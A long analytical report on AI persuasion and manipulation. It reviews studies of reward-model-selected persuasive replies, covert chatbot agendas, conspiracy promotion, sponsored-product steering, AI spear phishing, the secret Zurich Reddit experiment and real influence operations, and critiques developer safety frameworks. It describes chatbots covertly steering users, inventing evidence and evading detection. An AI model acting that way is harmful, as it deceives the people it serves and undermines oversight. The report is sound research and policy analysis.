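Choosing replies by predicted belief change is the method closest to the search that Trevor describes. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched the effect of the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. So a group without its own frontier model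 can build a persuasive chatbot if it has tens of thousands of conversations with before-and-after ratings.

Personalisation never added more than a point to the models' persuasive effect. The researchers gave the models each person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. They did not use years of behavioural data, as a platform could, but the result does not support the fear that a chatbot persuades people mainly by knowing about them.

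### More information, or a weakness in the listener?

The AI's advantage over people seems to come mostly from supplying more information. In the 2025 experiments, models that concentrated on facts moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Some techniques from psychology, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

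The 2026 experiments also linked persuasion to the number of checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their effects. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

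This is evidence against the theory that the AI had found a hidden flaw in human thinking. If it had, it should have kept some advantage when it wrote as briefly and slowly as a debater.

That explanation is incomplete, because slowing the AI changed more than the number of claims. It also made people feel less understood by the AI and find it more human. Seeming more human could matter, because *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a person. Those who believed it was an AI saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they changed their own minds more. Instant 300-word replies may therefore persuade partly because they make it obvious that an AI is writing them.

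Additional claims would explain only a small part of the reward model's 2.3-point gain. It added about 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, which at 0.3 points each comes to about 0.35 points. The rest may come from better facts, or a better order or tone, but nobody has shown what it consists of. This unexplained part of the results fits Trevor's argument best.

Any persuader can exploit the fact that listeners can't check claims during a conversation. In a conversation of typical length (14 minutes), 37 claims works out to one every 23 seconds. Giving people reasons they have no time to check is closer to manipulation than to persuasion, even if it looks like an argument. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. In the 2025 study, the changes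 that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Information can lead people towards false beliefs as well as away from them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The researchers' fact-checking software rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

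Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. A version with its safeguards removed had about the same effect, so the safeguards made little difference. People rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and said they learned more, when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it.

Arguing against the theory also produced more very large changes, with 16 per cent of people moving 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when the chatbot argued in favour. It also had much more effect on what people said they would post online. In a later experiment, the share who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 points after the chatbot argued against it. After the chatbot argued in favour, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, and even the largest rise could have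 been due to chance.

When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief in the conspiracy theories it promoted by 4.6 points, about two thirds less than without that instruction. It remained almost as effective at arguing against them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not make the case, and often argued the other side while setting out the facts. In the rest it still had some success, because a selection of true facts can suggest a false conclusion, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss.

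Safeguards varied widely between companies. In the later experiment, the researchers gave four leading models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

Costello and colleagues could also reverse the increase in belief. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came straight after the first conversation and addressed exactly what each person had just been told, which seldom happens outside a study. The participants were also undecided, so the results may not apply to firm believers or sceptics.

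### Steering people towards sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured choices instead of opinions. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others.

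| Interface | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance, so the labels gave little protection, if any. Concealment roughly halved the chatbot's advantage over the search page but made the bias hard to notice. Only 14.6 per cent of those users noticed any, and the detection score, which also required naming the right books, was 9.5 per cent.

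Readers could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, and they kept promoted books no less often than the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Most people stood by their choice, but most had already preferred a dollar to the book. It is also easier to steer someone between unfamiliar novels than between larger choices such as mortgages.

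### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

A company that wanted to shift opinion quietly would have to do it during conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 American voters. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid participants to use it for four weeks to get used to it, then for eight more.

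During those eight weeks, one group's chatbot followed secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these other groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

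Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.069, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. If the final survey had been a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points. The estimated change from covert persuasion was 1 point, which could be due to chance.

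One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject. That share would have been higher if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks, when only a third of users had encountered the subject, the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page.

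They could estimate the effect on people whom the arguments did reach. Among those who finished the study, the secret instructions raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected nobody else,

$$\text{effect on those reached} = \frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

That is still only a fifth of 0.36, so the lack of openings explains a factor of two and something else must explain a factor of five. The covert conversations contained much less argument. Sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, though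 Velez and colleagues caution that these people were not a random selection.

Hearing more covert arguments did not seem to persuade users more. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for such arguments heard more than twice as many as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

Some users sensed that something was wrong. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages. A company could make its chatbot try to persuade users more aggressively, but more people would notice. In May 2025, X's chatbot Grok made headlines when it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

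### A chatbot that learns from each user

The field experiment did not test the kind of system that Trevor fears, because its chatbot followed fixed instructions, was not trained to persuade, and never learned which remarks had worked.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report gains from training of up to 51 per cent. If training had roughly the same proportional effect here, it would raise the covert effect from 0.034 to about 0.05. A system that learned from its users might do better than that by discovering when and how to raise the subject, which the system did poorly with fixed instructions.

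But a system that learns to change users' minds would need a way to measure its success. Velez and colleagues asked users about basic income in seven weekly surveys and detected no effect in any of them, although each covered more than 2,300 people. This difficulty is an obstacle but doesn't prove that users are safe, because a company with hundreds of millions of users could detect much smaller effects.

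The experiment also covered one little-discussed issue, on which the researchers expected opinions to be easy to change. They expect smaller effects on issues that already divide the parties. They did not test a chatbot that draws on slanted sources. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

### Looking for the effects in elections

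*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds almost no sign of the influence that should be visible by now if AI is so persuasive. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans did about 90 per cent of that spending but lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, 1.7 per cent replied. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign campaigns that used its models covered five, none of which had gained a real audience.

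Tadepalli argues that the studies make persuasion easy because participants have volunteered their attention and probably don't hold strong views on the subject, whereas a voter can ignore the message.

The reply rate is the best of this evidence. If everyone who replied had moved by 21 percentage points, as people did in the open conversation about basic income, the average shift across all the voters the campaign contacted would have been less than 0.4 points, too small for any poll to detect. The missing effect in the results therefore shows that AI reached few people, but little about how it affected them. The polling error is weaker evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and advertisements differ from conversations. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

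The need to get voters' attention also limits how much money AI can save a campaign. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but limited because generating text costs almost nothing, while a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

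Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what AI can do, because ethical researchers don't let it lie freely. The covert AI accounts on Reddit described in the next section weren't restricted in this way.

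Politics may also be a poor place to look for chatbots' influence, because users have to raise the subject and they seldom raise elections. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Someone who asks a chatbot to suggest a book has already chosen the subject and is paying attention. The gap between study results and ordinary life should therefore be smaller for shopping and any other decision on which people ask a chatbot for advice.

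Two forum posts argue that we can infer little from the present about more capable systems. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a friend's view that society adapts to new tricks and pushes back. The post replies that some historical figures gained great power by persuasion anyway, and that an AI could do the same through people it chose to support. But a great many others tried this and failed, so the examples show that it is possible, not that it is easy.

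*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that influences people in many parts of their lives. According to the post, such a system could not convince anybody that 1 + 1 = 3, but it might persuade most people to do something slightly unusual, such as ceasing to trust a longtime adviser. The AI would not need to be extraordinarily eloquent to do this if people already relied on it for most of their information. Users of the chatbot in the eight-week experiment did not depend on it in this way, since they could get their news and advice elsewhere.

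## Judging what outsiders can do without owning a platform

Trevor thinks only a few technology companies and the largest intelligence agencies hold the data needed to find new ways of manipulating people. An outsider could still run its own experiments if it could reach targets, measure their responses, run enough trials to tell a good method from a lucky one, and avoid detection while the trials last.

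*Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists governments, political parties, private companies, citizens' groups and people seeking money among those who try to manipulate opinion online. The table compares a platform with four kinds of outsider.

| | Access to targets | Measurable response | Enough trials | Freedom from detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Everyone who opens the app | Everything users do there, but not what they believe | Up to billions of views a day | High, unless staff or auditors speak out |
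| Advertiser | Anyone the platform will sell | Clicks and purchases | As many as the budget buys | Low: the platform sees every advertisement |
| Political campaign | Voters' phone numbers, plus advertising | Replies, donations and polls, but not votes | Thousands of conversations | Low: rivals and reporters are watching |
| Criminal group | Anyone with an email address or account | Money and passwords | Many cheap attempts, until someone blocks the accounts | Must hide from platforms, banks and police |
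| State | Fake accounts, hired firms and its own media | Views and likes, plus whatever its spies learn | Many posts but often few real readers | Must hide its role abroad, less so at home |

Fraudsters can measure their success most directly, because they want money and can count it. Anyone who wants to change opinions usually has to rely on clicks, likes or survey answers.

Owning the interface doesn't guarantee access to users' attention either. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week experiment in which a chatbot made covert arguments about basic income. They calculate that without the economic news and suggested topics they added, they would have needed 11 more weeks to expose as many users to those arguments. In an earlier test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five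 times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

### Phishing written by machines

Outsiders were automating personalised deception years before ChatGPT. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, Seymour and Tully (2016) described a neural network that wrote tweets containing a link to chosen people, on subjects those people had posted about. In tests on 90 users, they reported a success rate of between 30 and 66 per cent. An earlier program that wrote emails had drawn only 2 replies to 41 messages, because its English was odd. Odd English stood out less on Twitter, where users were accustomed to short messages in broken English.

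Seymour and Tully compared their result with 5 to 14 per cent for bulk phishing and 45 per cent for phishing written by hand. They took those figures from other research and had no control group. Their software looked for users who seemed likely to respond, so some of its success may have come from the choice of targets. They noted that the software could do nothing against people who kept their posts private.

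Language models have since solved the problem of odd English. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people to receive one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link.

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
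| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human help | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so 12 per cent of the control group is three people. By the rule of 16, groups this small can reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points. The AI emails clearly beat the ordinary one, but the experiment could have missed even a large difference between the AI's emails and the experts'.

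It is also unclear how much the personal details helped. The AI built a separate profile of each recipient. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering university people a research collaboration, and it did as well as the AI's emails.

Participants may have been easier to fool than strangers would be, because they had signed up for a study, told the researchers their field and university or employer, and expected marketing emails in return. And someone who clicks a link may still refuse to type in a password.

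The study makes a stronger case that AI lowers the cost of such attacks. The software found accurate and useful information about 88 per cent of the participants, whom a human attacker would have to research one at a time. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when it targets many people.

Defenders can use the same models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15 per cent, which would make a filter unusable.

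Ethical limits make better measurements hard to get. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studies emails that AI writes from public social media posts, but measures how suspicious they look to volunteers, because sending them to the people they target would raise serious ethical concerns. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) showed 25 people text messages written for them, some by GPT-4 and some by humans, and asked which ones they would click on. People may behave differently when a message arrives without warning on a busy day.

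### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling them. The forum has 3.8 million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster who is persuaded can award the reply a "delta". These deltas give outsiders a public record of which messages changed somebody's mind, which most platforms lack.

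The team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that humans first reviewed the replies to keep out harmful or unethical content. The forum's moderators gave further details in an announcement on 26 April 2025, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. For some replies, the software received the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another language model from that person's earlier posts. Some accounts used invented identities, including that of a rape victim. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked.

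The best-known claim about the results is that the AI's comments were six times as persuasive as human ones. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media watchdog, repeated it from another news outlet. The figure is weak evidence because the researchers never published the study and the human comments were ordinary replies from other forum members, which are often hurried or meant only as jokes. In the controlled comparison with human persuaders described earlier, AI moved opinion 2.7 times as far as randomly chosen laypeople did.

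Reddit's automatic defences made the experiment harder but did not stop it. Its spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everybody else, according to a report by the technology site 404 Media that Administrata reposted. The article *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, from heise online, mentions 13 accounts, which is the number left.

Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media. He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. The university at first stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. In a later statement, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users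 with AI-generated comments* (2025), it promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such projects, and said the researchers had decided not to publish their results.

One scientific argument for secrecy is that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, so an experiment that announces its AI accounts measures something different. But researchers can hide a chatbot's purpose from people who have agreed to take part in a study, as Velez and colleagues did. The moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams, and they pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with an archive of the forum instead of experimenting on its members. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) also called the Zurich experiment unethical while defending open experiments that serve the public.

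For four months, a small academic team was able to target users, measure persuasion and get past the filters without Reddit's help. Someone with worse intentions could do the same, though it would be harder elsewhere because few online communities ask members to report when they have changed their minds.

### Swarms of AI accounts

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns about a larger version of this. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. The main danger it describes is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm can make one operator look like thousands of independent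 citizens.

Schroeder and colleagues also predict that swarms with enough feedback "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions at machine speed. This would be the search that Trevor describes, but run by an outsider.

AI agents can write a million versions quickly, but real people still have to see them in each test. Detecting a rise in click rate from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 3,100 views per version, so a million tests of two versions each would need about 6.2 billion views, more than eleven times the number in Upworthy's entire archive. A swarm could run a few hundred such tests with a couple of million real views. A popular network of accounts could get that many, but most of the operations that companies have exposed got far fewer.

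Schroeder and colleagues themselves give a reason for doubt. During Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute these results partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could remove. But if the campaign's main problem was that few people saw its posts, writing them faster would not have solved it.

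A simulation in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) suggests how a swarm might find readers. It modelled how posts spread through a real social network that contains fake accounts. Low-quality posts were most likely to go viral when the fake accounts infiltrated a community by getting real users to follow them. Targeting influential or vulnerable people reduced the damage, so in this model, at least, picking out the most suggestible users is a poor way to spread a message widely.

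### How far real operations have reached

AI companies now publish reports on the people they catch misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays in one community on one platform) to Category Six. Anthropic put one operation in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four.

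The operation in Category Four supplied pro-Russian material to a radio station in the Central African Republic, which broadcast it every day. In general, the widest real audiences came through state media, which already had listeners and viewers before AI. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, but most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response.

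A platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, sold by a company in Istanbul, came closer to what Trevor describes. It combined voter records and census data for all 222 constituencies with about a thousand fake accounts on X, and its dashboards tracked the likes and views each target received. But the fake accounts produced many of those views, and a customer could set how many artificial views a politician should get. A learning system rewarded on these numbers would mostly learn what its own bots do.

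OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports similar findings. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI. OpenAI also gave the lowest rating, Category One, to a China-linked campaign that spread false claims about the company's handling of user data.

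A company can report only the operations it has caught, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to catch. Anthropic also shut several down before they could build an audience. Still, the operations had many sponsors and methods, and some had months to find readers. If AI-written propaganda attracted people by itself, more of these operations should have succeeded.

Deception aimed at individuals seems to work better. One Iranian opposition network had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were being deceived. OpenAI's report describes a fraud ring in Cambodia that ran a fake dating service for young Indonesian men. The ring bought social media advertisements aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Those who responded talked first to a flirtatious chatbot and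 then to human staff who had help from AI. The fraudsters' records suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

The ring did not need to own a platform's data, because it could pay to use the platform's targeting. In another case from Cambodia, criminals posed as law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. The FBI warned the public that this scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

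### Chatbots that text voters

Political campaigns can reach people directly because they have voters' phone numbers. A growing number used AI to text voters before the 2026 American midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Even Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI", decided to use them.

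A human usually writes and sends the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia of the texting company Vector Political said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. That is 5 to 20 long conversations for every 1,000 people contacted. His company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 10 per 1,000 texts. These figures come from a company selling the service, and the campaign mentioned earlier got replies from only 1.7 per cent of voters.

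The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter had predicted this difficulty in The Spokesman-Review, saying it would be very hard to get people even to engage with such chatbots outside experiments. Those who do reply are probably more interested in politics than most, and many may already support the candidate.

Campaigns use what voters tell the chatbots to shape later messages, so they also have a learning loop, though a slow one. Suppose a company divided 25,000 conversations equally among ten scripts and asked everybody at the end how they would vote. With 2,500 people per script, it could detect a difference of 0.08 standard deviations between two scripts. That would be enough to find an unusually good script, but not the small improvements that a platform can detect.

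So far the chatbots seem built for a simpler job. Convos, one of the companies that sell them, trains its models on the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Campaigns also have less room for secrecy than fraudsters, because North Dakota and California require them to say in the first message that the voter is talking to a machine.

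### Old tricks at a lower price

Outsiders can now deceive people cheaply, in fluent language and with details that fit the target. Researchers have demonstrated this in experiments, and criminals and governments are doing it. None of the cases shows an outsider's software discovering a new kind of manipulation by experimenting on people.

The phishing software that Heiding and colleagues tested relied on well-known principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, from a popular textbook list. The Cambodian fraud followed a romance-scam pattern much older than AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one apparently new tactic, in which China-linked accounts posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer criticising the United States. But this was a new use of fake admirers, an old device, rather than a newly found weakness in human thinking.

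Anthropic's report describes one real case of automated trial and error, aimed at software rather than people. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test whether security products detected its malware, then change and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The agents got a clear result each time and could try again immediately. An attacker who experiments on people has to wait for each response, often cannot tell why someone did not reply, and risks being reported to the police or the platform with every attempt. Even with its automated tools, this group used no entirely new technique, and neither did the others in the report's section on cyberattacks.

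If an outsider does find a new technique this way, it may well be a criminal group, because payments provide a quick and reliable measure of success. Detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent in the share of targets who pay takes about 85 people per version. A group that deals with a few hundred people at a time could therefore notice a trick that doubled its success rate, but not one that improved it by a tenth. Investigators who seize such a group's records could look for signs of such a discovery: several versions tested on similar people, a winning version that no member had proposed, and continued success with new victims.

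## Setting limits as an AI developer or a regulator

Training pushes a system toward whatever its developer rewards, so choosing the reward is the developer's first safeguard. Clicks, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings are plentiful, but they record only people's immediate reactions. A developer can give more weight to facts that a pleasing reply cannot change, such as whether a booking exists, and to survey answers collected a week later, when users know how the advice turned out. These later answers are scarce. If one user in 200 responds, 100,000 conversations produce 500 answers, and the developer will probably train a second model to predict the rest. The system can then learn to exploit that model's errors, as AdLlama did with its reward model.

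Developers also decide what information the system gets about each user. The simulations with vulnerable users showed that hiding a user's profile changes who gets bad advice, but the system is still rewarded for giving it until the developer changes the reward.

Before testing a new version, the developer should write down which result would stop its release. Finding no statistically significant increase in harm is not enough reason to approve it. Suppose the old version gives 16 harmful replies in 16,000 conversations and the new one gives 20 in the same number. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the plausible range is from 8 fewer harmful replies to 16 more, so the new version might have doubled the rate. A developer who had decided to accept at most 8 more harmful replies could not release it on this evidence.

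With ten times as many conversations, and harmful replies rising from 160 to 200, the increase is statistically significant. But the range is now 3 to 77 more harmful replies, which is within the corresponding limit of 80. The developer would know that the new version is probably a little worse and could still release it under the rule. A limit of 8 in 16,000 might be sensible for flattery but would be far too high for encouraging suicide.

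### Google DeepMind's threshold

Several leading AI companies publish frameworks that state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a "Critical Capability Level" for it. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory and expects to revise it.

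An alert threshold below the critical level is meant to give early warning. If a model reaches it, staff analyse the risk and plan a response, which may be only to raise the alert threshold if they judge the model still far from dangerous. If a model reaches the critical level, the company may release it only after an internal body approves a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In judging that risk, the company may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. This makes sense for one company, but if every company does this, each can cite the others' releases to justify its own.

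Outsiders cannot check how strict the alert threshold is, because neither the framework nor the model card gives the odds ratio that would have triggered the alert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports only that the model's highest result, an odds ratio of 3.6, did not reach the threshold. At that ratio, if 20 per cent of people in the comparison group changed their minds, about 47 per cent would do so after talking to the model.

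The odds ratios also depend on the comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies, using the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with a chatbot that had a covert goal, and the rest read cards that favoured one side. The odds ratios therefore measure how much more a slanted conversation influences people than slanted reading does. They might be larger if the comparison were with neutral information or none.

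Half of the chatbots were told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The others had the same kind of goal but were told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies from the first group contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent from the second. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition. On investments, the instructions to manipulate helped on one of four measures. On supplements, the chatbots told not to deceive were less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had.

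For a developer, counting manipulative phrases is a poor substitute for measuring what people do, and passing a test in one country or subject may not mean passing it in another. Of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and those in the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) includes Google DeepMind's caution that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company has published the materials, so other developers can run the same tests.

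The test that Google DeepMind ran before releasing Gemini 3 Pro was much smaller, with 610 participants, of whom 421 talked with a chatbot and 189 read cards (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). An ethics committee of outside academics approved the study. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when nobody had told it to persuade. The company saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

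A result of "no significant difference" is weak reassurance from a test of this size, because a new model could be considerably more manipulative than the old one and still pass. By the rule of 16, even a test with two groups of 421 can reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more when around half the people change their minds.

The threshold also covers only misuse, in which somebody sets out to manipulate people with the model, so it leaves out a chatbot that learns to flatter because users reward flattery. And since it concerns ability rather than willingness, a model below it may still do whatever a manipulator asks. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked leading models to argue for things like joining a terrorist group. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Gemini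 3 Pro was the most compliant model tested, agreeing to almost any request without any trick to get around its safeguards, although Google DeepMind had a formal threshold for manipulation at the time.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fifteen pages to harmful manipulation, including tests by outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation.

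### Other companies and the European code

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025. The first version, a beta from late 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a chatbot that swung an election might not qualify.

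OpenAI says it now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*) objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "Research Category", its class for possible severe risks that do not yet meet the criteria.

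This objection is hard to answer. The evidence from elections and field experiments is some reason for OpenAI not to rank persuasion with biological weapons, but the company could have kept measuring it with little effort. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update nine days after the new framework. The old persuasion category would probably not have stopped the update, because it graded a model's power to change beliefs, while the update confirmed beliefs that users already held.

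In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, because the company considered the ability too poorly understood. Anthropic relies on rules for its model's behavior in a published constitution, which forbids Claude from manipulating users and treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Such a rule addresses covert influence directly, but it sets no test result that would hold back a release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the abilities it assesses.

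The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation to the risks it considers in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a July comparison of AI companies. The group urges OpenAI to adopt measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, to notify authorities when a model crosses one, and to end its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers. Google DeepMind's promise on disclosure is loosely worded. The company "aims" to inform governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses a material risk that the company has not reduced.

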